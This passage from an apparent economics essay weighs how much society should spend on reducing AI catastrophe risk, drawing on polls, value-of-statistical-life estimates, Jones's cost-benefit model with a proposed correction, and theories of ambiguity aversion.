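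The choices also depend on which consequences researchers include. *Navigating Public Policy Responses to a Pandemic* presented 547 adults with future scenarios that combined health risks, lost household income and a higher risk of mental illness, since Covid-19 restrictions that limited infection also caused other harms. AI safety measures could have side effects too. A rule that delays a dangerous model may also delay a useful medicine, and a survey that mentioned only taxes would leave out that delay.

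### What polls about AI measure

No survey seems to have asked people what they would pay for a stated reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe. The closest figures come from economic models. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, an imaginary planner acting for society would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. The planner is comparing extinction with an endless future of AI-driven abundance. The 70% depends on how good the model assumes that future will be, and it isn't evidence of what the public would pay.

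Polls show that people want rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. They preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. A guaranteed off switch had 86% support. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on the main safety questions.

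None of these questions included a price, so a voter who would pay $5 a year for the standards and one who would pay $5,000 would both have counted towards the 78%. Support for a ban also depended on the wording. When the poll described a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% supported banning it, but only 38% did when the alternative to a ban came with safeguards.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a survey experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between two imaginary proposals at a time for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

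People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation (about 56% against 44%). This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to rule out chance. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while those with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favoured it less strongly.

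The result is a moderate preference that concerns ordinary uses of AI more than extinction. But researchers could use the method to estimate a price by adding a tax to each proposal. Suppose that aiming at safety raised the chance of choosing a proposal by 12 percentage points, and each extra $100 in yearly tax lowered it by 6. People would then be willing to pay about $200 a year for a proposal that aimed at safety. Researchers would still need to tell people how much safer the proposal would make them, and check that they would pay more for a bigger improvement.

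The public can expect very safe AI when safety appears to be free. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Nine in ten said measures such as safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust (Noetel, 2026). The university contrasts these expectations with experts' estimates of AI risk, which it says are at least 4,000 times higher than the risk of dying on a commercial flight. That multiple is hard to interpret because a year of AI development isn't obviously comparable to a single flight.

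Concern about AI is also more common than readiness to act on it. In October 2025 the Australian pollster Roy Morgan found that one in four people thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in five countries ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems in June 2025. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, warnings about existential risk were the least effective at mobilising them, and warnings about jobs and children were the most effective. Two of the researchers work for a foundation that campaigns on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to want that result. AI may have risen in the ranking since then, but a problem that people rank low is unlikely to receive much of their tax money.

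### How bad do people think extinction would be?

A survey on AI catastrophe would also have to decide how to describe the worst outcome. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare a future with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everyone.

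Almost everybody agrees that it would be worse for everyone to die than for 80% of people to die. The step from 80% to 100% involves far fewer deaths than the step from nobody to 80%, but it also ends humanity's future. Parfit thought it was the worse step and expected most people to disagree.

They did. Among British participants who ranked the three futures in the expected order, only 23% thought the final step was worse. Other participants answered changed versions of the question:

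| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survival would lead to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. The zebra and infertility versions weaken that focus, and the last two versions draw attention to the future. Oxford students' responses shifted the same way, from 37% in the plain version to 77% in the happy one.

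Answers to the plain question are consistent with valuing only the lives of people now alive, which makes a catastrophe that kills 80% of people 80% as bad as extinction. But adding one paragraph about the future roughly tripled the share of people who rejected that view. People could therefore name very different prices for preventing extinction depending on how a survey describes the future, even if the probability, the number of deaths and the cost stay the same.

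On average, a separate group of 183 Americans rated funding to reduce extinction risk as more important than funding for areas such as education, health care and social security, giving it 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally important. These ratings make it hard to argue that the public doesn't care about extinction risk. But participants gave up nothing by choosing a high rating, and few voters would accept the cuts to schools and pensions that their answers seem to imply.

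### How wages reveal the value of a life

Wages avoid some of the problems with surveys, because workers give up real money or accept real danger. Economists collect data on thousands of jobs and estimate an equation of roughly this form:

yearly pay = *a* + *b* × yearly risk of death + the effects of education, experience, industry and other differences.

The number *b* is the VSL. Viscusi's figure of about $1,000 a year for a 1-in-10,000 risk corresponds to a *b* of $10 million.

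The equation works only if workers have a fair idea of the danger and can choose between jobs. A risky job may also be noisy or exhausting, and part of the extra pay may compensate for that rather than for the danger. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so their pay may understate what the average person would want.

For AI, the greater limitation is still that wage data cover only small risks, far below a whole percentage point.

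### Does the value hold for a 1% risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) in a cost-benefit model. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $86,000 according to Stanford GSB (2026).

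Limited wealth lowers the amount a person would really pay. To see by how much, suppose somebody has $2 million to spend over the rest of their life, including future earnings. Their utility rises with the logarithm of that amount, and they value small risks at a VSL of $10 million. If *W* is their wealth and *p* the risk, the most they would pay to remove it is

*W* × (1 − exp(−*p* × VSL ÷ *W*)).

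| Risk removed | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $97,500 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $787,000 |
| 50% | $5,000,000 | $1,836,000 |

Multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life (VSL) is nearly right for a 1% risk but clearly wrong for 10%, and for 50% it gives an amount the person could never pay.

The $100,000 figure for a 1% risk assumes that the payment can be spread over time. If it all had to come out of one year's income of $86,000, the same formula would give about $59,000. With stronger risk aversion, so that halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable instead of twice as valuable, it would give about $46,000. One person can borrow to spread the cost, but the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. The $100,000 would therefore be far too high if a danger required all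 the spending this year, but much closer to right if the danger and the spending were both spread over two decades.

Wealth also differs between people. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) examines how differences in both risk and wealth affect these valuations. In the logarithmic example, somebody with a tenth of the wealth might pay about a tenth as much for the same small reduction in risk. Adding up such amounts for a worldwide danger would give most of the weight to people in rich countries. National governments usually avoid this problem at home by using one VSL for everybody, but there is no agreed figure for the whole world.

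The American response to Covid-19 gives a rough check on the $100,000. Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. That is about $3,400 per person at today's income. It implies a value of about $1.1 million per statistical life if the response removed the entire risk, or about $3.4 million if it removed only a third. Both are well below the official VSL of $10 million. But this is weak evidence that the official VSL is too high, because nobody chose the 4% as the most they were willing to pay, and some of the activity would have been lost even if people had not cared about the deaths.

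### Does it hold when everybody could die?

A worker who accepts a dangerous job knows that their family would probably survive them. The family might inherit savings and receive compensation, and friends could help raise the children. Extinction would kill the family and friends too. A parent who would accept $1,000 to take a 1-in-10,000 risk of death alone would presumably want much more if their children had to share the risk.

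Economists can allow for this by giving each child a VSL too. But if they also add what the parents would pay to protect the child, they may count the same life twice. The household also shares one budget, so its members can't each spend all of it on safety.

Wage studies can't capture some of what people would lose. Many people care whether their language, their work or humanity itself continues after they die, and no job puts those at risk. The answers that Schubert and colleagues collected suggest that this concern is real but easy to overlook, since many people let it decide their answer only after a reminder.

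The VSL also gives the same value to preventing two very different disasters. In a country of 340 million people, a certainty that 1% will die and a 1% chance that everybody will die both mean 3.4 million expected deaths. At $10 million each, preventing either would be worth $34 trillion before any allowance for limited wealth. But in the first case more than 336 million people would survive and could rebuild what was lost, whereas in the second there might be no survivors. A government that thinks the second is worse has to add a separate value for the population's survival, which can't be estimated from workers' wages.

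## How much AI safety spending does cost-benefit analysis support?

To turn a VSL into a budget for AI safety, a government also has to estimate how large the risk is and how much its spending would reduce it. There are many estimates of the risk, but very little evidence on what the spending would achieve.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

People who work on AI often give a *p(doom)*, their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Some people also use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

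A 2023 survey asked more than 2,500 AI researchers to estimate the probability of outcomes such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. Only some versions of the question set a deadline, so these figures aren't estimates of the risk over the next decade.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent forecasts with dates. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

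| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Linear interpolation between the rapid forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives a risk of such a catastrophe of about 2% by the end of 2036. If it killed half of humanity on average, each person's risk of dying in it over the next ten years would be about 1%.

The same experts think a smaller disaster is much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

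### How much money goes to AI safety?

*AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, and the totals may count some money twice because funders give to each other.

These totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies. Company spending is hard to measure because research that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one figure from Anthropic, which devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety during one week of 2026.

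The $1.8 billion from philanthropists is about 0.006% of American GDP. Even if companies and governments together spent ten times as much, the total would be only about 0.06% of GDP. By comparison, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones thinks the right amount is far higher. His simplest argument is that society gave up 4% of GDP during Covid-19, so if AI is at least as dangerous, it might be worth giving up a similar share. Earlier work he co-wrote estimated that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. But the pandemic's cost came mostly in one year, and 4% of one year's GDP spread over a decade is only 0.4% a year.

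Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a draft from March of that year, builds a model to find the best amount. One decision-maker stands for the whole population and divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a dangerous period, humanity either goes extinct or survives. The decision-maker maximises

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*,

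where u(*c*) is the utility of consumption during the dangerous period, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the utility of life afterwards and β discounts it because it comes later.

The best choice satisfies a *first-order condition*: the last dollar spent on safety must be worth as much as the consumption it replaces. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the condition is

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

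Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, and he assumes a risk of 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption, which is $56,000 a year. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life (0.01 × 1% × 180) gives about 1.8% of GDP.

For his main results, Jones assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If society spends a share *s* of GDP for *T* years, the remaining risk is

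(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^(*sT*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction without safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| VSL | Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
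| *T* | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also assumes that halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them, and he discounts the future by about 1% a year. He reduces the value of a life because people will have lived ten more years by the time the danger arrives. After this reduction and the discounting, the value of a life is about $6.8 million, or 122 years of consumption. The baseline gives no value to future generations.

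In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 5.9% of GDP, the lowest of the main cases, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the decision-maker also cares about a future population as large as today's.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the table. The best share of GDP to spend on AI safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is roughly 170 times what the philanthropists expect to give in 2026.

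### Do the baseline figures add up?

Spending 15.8% of $56,000 for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. It removes 0.33 percentage points of risk, which is worth about $33,000 if a statistical life is valued at $10 million. The cost is more than twice the benefit. Even if the spending removed all of the removable risk, the benefit would be only $50,000, still less than the cost.

The draft seems to reach its answer by counting ten years of benefits against one year of costs. It measures the value of life in single years of consumption, and it calculates the fall in risk from all ten years of spending. But the consumption people give up enters the calculation only once, as if they gave it up for a single year. In the baseline, the draft's condition for the best share is

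1 ÷ (1 − *s*)² = 4.23 × 2^(−10*s*).

The left side is the cost of spending slightly more and the right side is the benefit. The 4.23 is the product of 10 years, ln 2, the 0.5% risk that spending could remove, and the 122 years of consumption that a life is worth. The equation holds when *s* is 15.8%. But if people give up consumption in all ten years, the left side should be 10 ÷ (1 − *s*)². When *s* is zero, the cost is then 10 and the benefit is 4.23, so even the first dollar returns only 42 cents and the best share to spend is zero.

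If the spending were a single payment, the first dollar would still return 42 cents, because both the cost and the spending that lowers the risk would occur in one year.

Counting every year's cost has the same effect on the result as dividing the risk by ten. The corrected result is therefore 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk, figures the draft gave for risks of 0.5% and 1%. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, no spending is worthwhile until the risk over the decade reaches about 2.4%.

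The table gives the return on the first dollar spent in some of Jones's other cases. If the return is below $1, the best share to spend is zero.

| Change from the baseline | Best share in the draft | Corrected return on the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
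| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% | $1.55 |

Only the last case still supports any spending, and the best amount to spend in that case falls from 29.5% of GDP to about 5%. Spending nothing would be best in roughly 85% of the simulations instead of 33%.

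Jones used the same equations and baseline in slides from August 2025. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of its scenarios. If the chapter counts costs as the draft does, it needs the same correction.

Part of Jones's argument still holds. If the risk over the next decade is 5%, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year, or more than $2 trillion in the United States. If the risk is 3%, it supports spending 2.7% of GDP a year. The experts' rapid-progress forecasts imply a risk of death closer to 1%, but some researchers' estimates are well above 5%.

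The case for smaller budgets depends on how much the first few billion dollars would achieve. Jones's formula makes early spending only slightly more effective than later spending, even when society spends trillions. But a new field often has cheap, useful work that nobody has done yet. His simpler calculation, which gave 1.8% of GDP, allows for this because it assumes that every 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by the same percentage, however small the budget. With the cost spread over ten years, that calculation still supports spending 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion.

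In his slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, or about a third of 1% of GDP. Spending that amount once would cost about $290 per American. If a life is valued at $6.8 million, the spending would pay for itself by lowering the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 23,000. A reduction that large seems possible, but we can't determine from the model whether the spending would achieve it.

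### Why the average of many answers can mislead

In each of Jones's simulations, the decision-maker knows the exact risk and the effectiveness of spending before choosing a budget, and the 8.1% is the average of those choices. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either exactly, and the best single budget can be quite different from that average.

If two levels of risk are equally likely to be right, and everything else is as in the corrected baseline, a government should use their average, because the benefit of spending is proportional to the risk.

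| Possible risks | Best share for each | Average of the two shares | Best single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | 0% or 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2% or 10% | 0% or 15.8% | 7.9% | 10.3% |

In the first case, averaging makes the budget seven times too large. The average risk is 2.5%, barely above the level at which spending becomes worthwhile. In the second case, averaging makes the budget too small because it treats a 2% risk as if it justified no spending.

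Across Jones's full set of simulations, with every year's cost included, the first dollar of spending returns about 50 cents on average. A government that accepted his ranges should therefore spend nothing, even though some spending is optimal in about 15% of the simulations. With a wider range of risks that Jones also tried, from 0% to 10%, the average return on the first dollar is nearly $2.50, so some spending is clearly worthwhile. A modest disagreement about how high the risk might be is therefore enough to reverse the result.

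### The 37% ceiling

Research on computer security suggests another limit on safety budgets. In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found that, under two broad families of assumptions about how well security spending works, a company protecting its information should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the same rule to controls on what AI agents may do.

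The 37% is 1 ÷ *e*, where *e* is about 2.718. To see where it comes from, let *L* be the expected loss without protection, and suppose that spending *z* reduces it to *L* × exp(−*kz*). A larger *k* means more effective spending. The total cost is

*L* × exp(−*kz*) + *z*,

which is lowest when *z* = ln(*kL*) ÷ *k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*kL*) ÷ *kL*. The share is never more than 1 ÷ *e*, which it reaches when *kL* equals *e*. If spending is less effective than that, much of it is wasted, and if *kL* is 1 or less the best amount is zero. If spending is more effective, a small amount removes most of the danger and the buyer can stop early.

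In Jones's baseline, spending could remove an expected loss of $50,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million. The ceiling on spending is about $18,400 per person over the decade, or 3.3% of consumption a year. The draft's 15.8% is almost five times as high. For a 5% risk, the ceiling rises to about 16% a year, so the corrected 8% is below it. But the ceiling is far above current spending and can't show whether that spending is too low.

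The rule also requires each extra dollar to reduce the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it, which may not be true of AI safety. Suppose instead that an $80 billion programme would remove a $100 billion expected loss, and that spending less would achieve nothing. The best choice is then to spend 80% of the expected loss. Safety research could be like this if a method for controlling advanced AI is useless until it is complete. Gordon and Loeb also compare average costs with average losses, so their rule leaves out any extra amount that a risk-averse society would pay.

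### A case that doesn't depend on future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the ordinary methods regulators use for road safety already justify much more spending to prevent catastrophes. Most arguments for very large safety budgets appeal to the trillions of people who might live if humanity survives, but Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to count those people.

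They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risk over the next century, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk, or about 1.85% in a decade. On these estimates, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

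Shulman and Thornley then consider a ten-year American programme to reduce all three risks. They put its cost at less than $400 billion and assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit cautiously:

- At least five ninths of people would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points.
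- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, and that share alone is more than the programme costs. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect. With that estimate, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

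Some health economists value a year of life in good health at much less than the VSL implies. At $100,000 per year of life, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at $412 billion, just above the cost. At the $50,000 that American analysts often use, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test unless it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no particular justification and hasn't kept up with inflation or incomes.

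The 0.1-percentage-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the claim is a judgement about effectiveness that no measurement supports. It also makes each dollar about 12 times as effective at preventing deaths as it is in Jones's baseline, which is most of the reason their programme passes the cost-benefit test and Jones's corrected baseline fails.

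Most of the spending that Shulman and Thornley propose is for protection against pandemics. Their measures cost about $320 billion, of which nearly $300 billion goes to biological threats and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The biological measures might pass a cost-benefit test even if extreme scenarios were left out, since Shulman and Thornley calculate that preventing another Covid-19 would be reason enough to fund them. So even if the programme as a whole passes, that doesn't show that the AI part is worth its cost.

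By the same cautious method, though, spending $10 billion on the AI part is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. Spread over ten years, $10 billion is $1 billion a year, less than the $1.8 billion philanthropists expect to give in 2026. Shulman and Thornley's figures support at least the current level of AI safety funding, but they don't show whether the next $10 billion or $100 billion would be equally useful.

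Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving out future generations. If the loss of all future people were overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly, which they expect voters to reject. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis could last and would reduce the risk almost as much. For measures that mostly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, they suggest that governments spend only what people today are willing to pay.

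### What governments pay to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but doubts that governments will spend close to what a VSL implies. She tests this by looking at asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

Since 2015 the United States has paid for a programme to find dangerous asteroids and learn to deflect them. In 2022 the programme changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimates that over ten years it lowered each American's risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Across 340 million people, this saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark, before discounting, is ten times higher.

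The gap could mean that people care less about extinction than a VSL implies. But in a 2023 survey only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that voters may fail to demand the right amount of spending because small probabilities are hard to judge. Her estimate depends on a guess that the programme halved the risk. Even an accurate estimate would only show what governments do, and they may be spending too little on asteroids as well.

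A more practical problem is that each country has a reason to let others pay, as with vaccine capacity. Chevalier notes that hardly any country outside the United States and Europe spends much on protection against asteroids. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that slows its own developers may encourage others to take more risks. Shulman and Thornley's programme avoids part of this problem, since it passes a cost-benefit test even when only American lives are counted. A more expensive programme might be worthwhile only if several countries shared the cost.

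### What if the cost is slower AI?

Money may not be the main thing developers give up to make AI safer. They can also divert computing power to safety research, which delays better models or leaves less for customers. Gan studies this choice by modeling a single AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, serving customers and improving its AI models.

The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the top experts. At first, 50% of the computing power goes to improving AI, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. With those shares, the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75%. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and also tries 25%.

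A regulator then allows the company to cut services to customers by up to 11.5% of their total value over the 18 months, or about two months of service. If the company takes all the extra computing for safety work from customers and uses more of it early, a 75% risk falls to 51%, and a 25% risk falls to 14%. Early work is more useful because its findings reduce all the later danger, and customers lose less while the models are weaker.

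Taking the computing power from research on better models would give safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it would also expose people to the models at that level for longer. It would also delay the day when the company finishes developing its models and can use those chips to serve customers. In the baseline, Gan finds that the computing power should come from customers if they would receive more than 63.5% of the company's computing power after that day. If they would receive less, they would lose little from the delay, and some should come from research too. According to Gan, at least 73% of one leading company's spending on computing in 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. At that share, taking computing power from research would sacrifice less than taking it from customers, however much computing customers could use later.

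Gan doesn't put a price on the lost services, but we can roughly compare their value with the reduction in risk. If AI services during those 18 months were worth as much as everything Americans now consume, losing two months of them would cost about $10,000 per person. If losing control meant death, and a life is worth $10 million, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk would justify that cost. Gan's smaller result is a reduction of 11 points, more than 100 times as large.

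Most of that benefit comes from the assumptions, however. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research to match a judgement that an initial 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research were much less effective, the same sacrifice would reduce the risk far less. Unlike Jones's baseline, Gan's calculation would still pass if the benefit were only a hundredth as large, because Gan assumes a much greater danger and much more effective research.

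Gan also compares plans that keep the shares constant. Safety could then receive up to 14.8% of all computing power, with the same limit on lost services and no change to research on better models. That is about 23% of the computing power that doesn't serve customers, compared with the 6% of research computing that Anthropic used for safety in the week it measured. Others have proposed shares of this size. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

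## Should society pay more because the probability is unknown?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so much that any single probability in a cost-benefit model can look arbitrary. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the probability of a loss. Whether a government should also pay more for protection depends partly on which theory of rational choice it accepts.

Under expected utility, the standard theory, not knowing the probability is no reason in itself to pay more. Suppose a government has two estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, 0.1% and 10%, and thinks they are equally likely to be right. Imagine 2,000 countries in this position. If the true chance is 0.1% in half of them and 10% in the other half, then on average one country in the first half and 100 in the second suffer the catastrophe. That is 101 out of 2,000, or 5.05%, the same as if every country had faced a known chance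 of 5.05%.

The formula gives the same answer. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, expected utility is

(1 − *p*) × utility without a catastrophe + *p* × utility after one.

Expected utility is linear in the probability of catastrophe, *p*, so averaging it over several possible values of *p* gives the same result as using the average *p*. Risk aversion can still justify paying more than the expected loss, but a government should pay the same whether experts all estimate 5.05% or give different estimates that average 5.05%.

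### Which average?

The 5.05% is the arithmetic mean of the two estimates. Their geometric mean, the square root of 0.1% × 10%, is 1%. A government that switched from the geometric to the arithmetic mean would value protection about five times as highly.

Both averages have weaknesses. If nine forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the arithmetic mean is 5.1%, almost all of it due to the tenth forecast, while the geometric mean is 0.19%. But a single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. The geometric means for catastrophe and no catastrophe also may not add up to 100%. For the original two estimates, they are 1% and 94.8%, so a forecaster has to rescale them.

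The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on why the forecasts differ. If they rest on rival accounts of how AI works, one of which is right, the example of the 2,000 countries supports the arithmetic mean. If forecasters are all reading the same evidence and tend to be wrong by some multiple, the geometric mean may be a better guess at the middle of the range. Even then, the government shouldn't treat that guess as certain. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.3%, 1% or 3%, the expected loss depends on the arithmetic mean of the three, about 1.4%.

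A government also need not weight the forecasts equally. If it considers the 0.1% estimate nine times as credible as the 10% estimate, it should use their weighted average, 1.09%. The geometric mean, 1%, is almost the same, so a government that uses it should have to justify giving the lower estimate about nine times as much weight.

Some economists doubt that any average is good enough. Bradley objected to averaging hurricane models with different structures. Accounts of AI catastrophe differ even more, since some involve engineered viruses and others involve systems that escape human control. Heal and Millner (2017) argue that uncertainty about climate change and species loss is so far-reaching that expected utility may leave out an important factor, people's lack of confidence in their information.

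### Two theories that support a loading

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility*. A person who follows it starts with a set *C* of probabilities that they take seriously. They judge each option by

the minimum, over every *P* in *C*, of expected utility under *P*,

and choose the option with the highest minimum. In other words, they assume the worst probability in the set for each option, then choose the best option on that basis.

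Consider a household with $50,000 that would lose half of it in a catastrophe, and whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. If it averages the estimates of 0.1% and 10%, it would pay about $1,720 to remove the danger. Under maxmin, it would act as if the chance were 10% and pay about $3,350.

This result depends only on the highest estimate in the set. If the household added a forecast of 50%, it would pay about $14,600, even if it thought that forecast was very unlikely to be right. Bradley notes that theories of choice under ambiguity offer surprisingly little guidance on how large the set should be. The insurers' alpha rule also depends on the extremes, but it is milder because it gives some weight to the lowest estimate.

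The *smooth model*, which the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses every estimate and how credible each one is. The person first calculates expected utility *U* under each possible probability. They then work out

φ⁻¹(E[φ(*U*)]),

where E is the average over the possible probabilities and φ is a function that rises more and more slowly. Because of its shape, a bad value of *U* lowers the result by more than an equally distant good value raises it. If φ is a straight line, the person is neutral towards ambiguity and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

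One convenient choice is φ(*U*) = −exp(−*aU*), where a larger *a* means more ambiguity aversion. The table applies it to the same household. The last column gives the amount above $1,720 as a percentage of the expected loss of about $1,260.

| Rule | Most the household would pay | Known probability with the same effect | Extra for ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $1,720 | 5.05% | 0% |
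| Smooth model, *a* = 10 | $2,000 | 5.9% | 22% |
| Smooth model, *a* = 50 | $2,730 | 8.1% | 80% |
| Maxmin | $3,350 | 10% | 129% |

The extra amounts cover roughly the same range as the loadings in the insurance surveys. But the theory doesn't determine *a*, so a government could justify adding 22% or 80% equally well.

*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) uses the smooth model to prove that ambiguity aversion always raises what people would pay to remove a risk completely. This is because removing the risk also removes all the uncertainty about its probability.

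### Is it rational to be averse to ambiguity?

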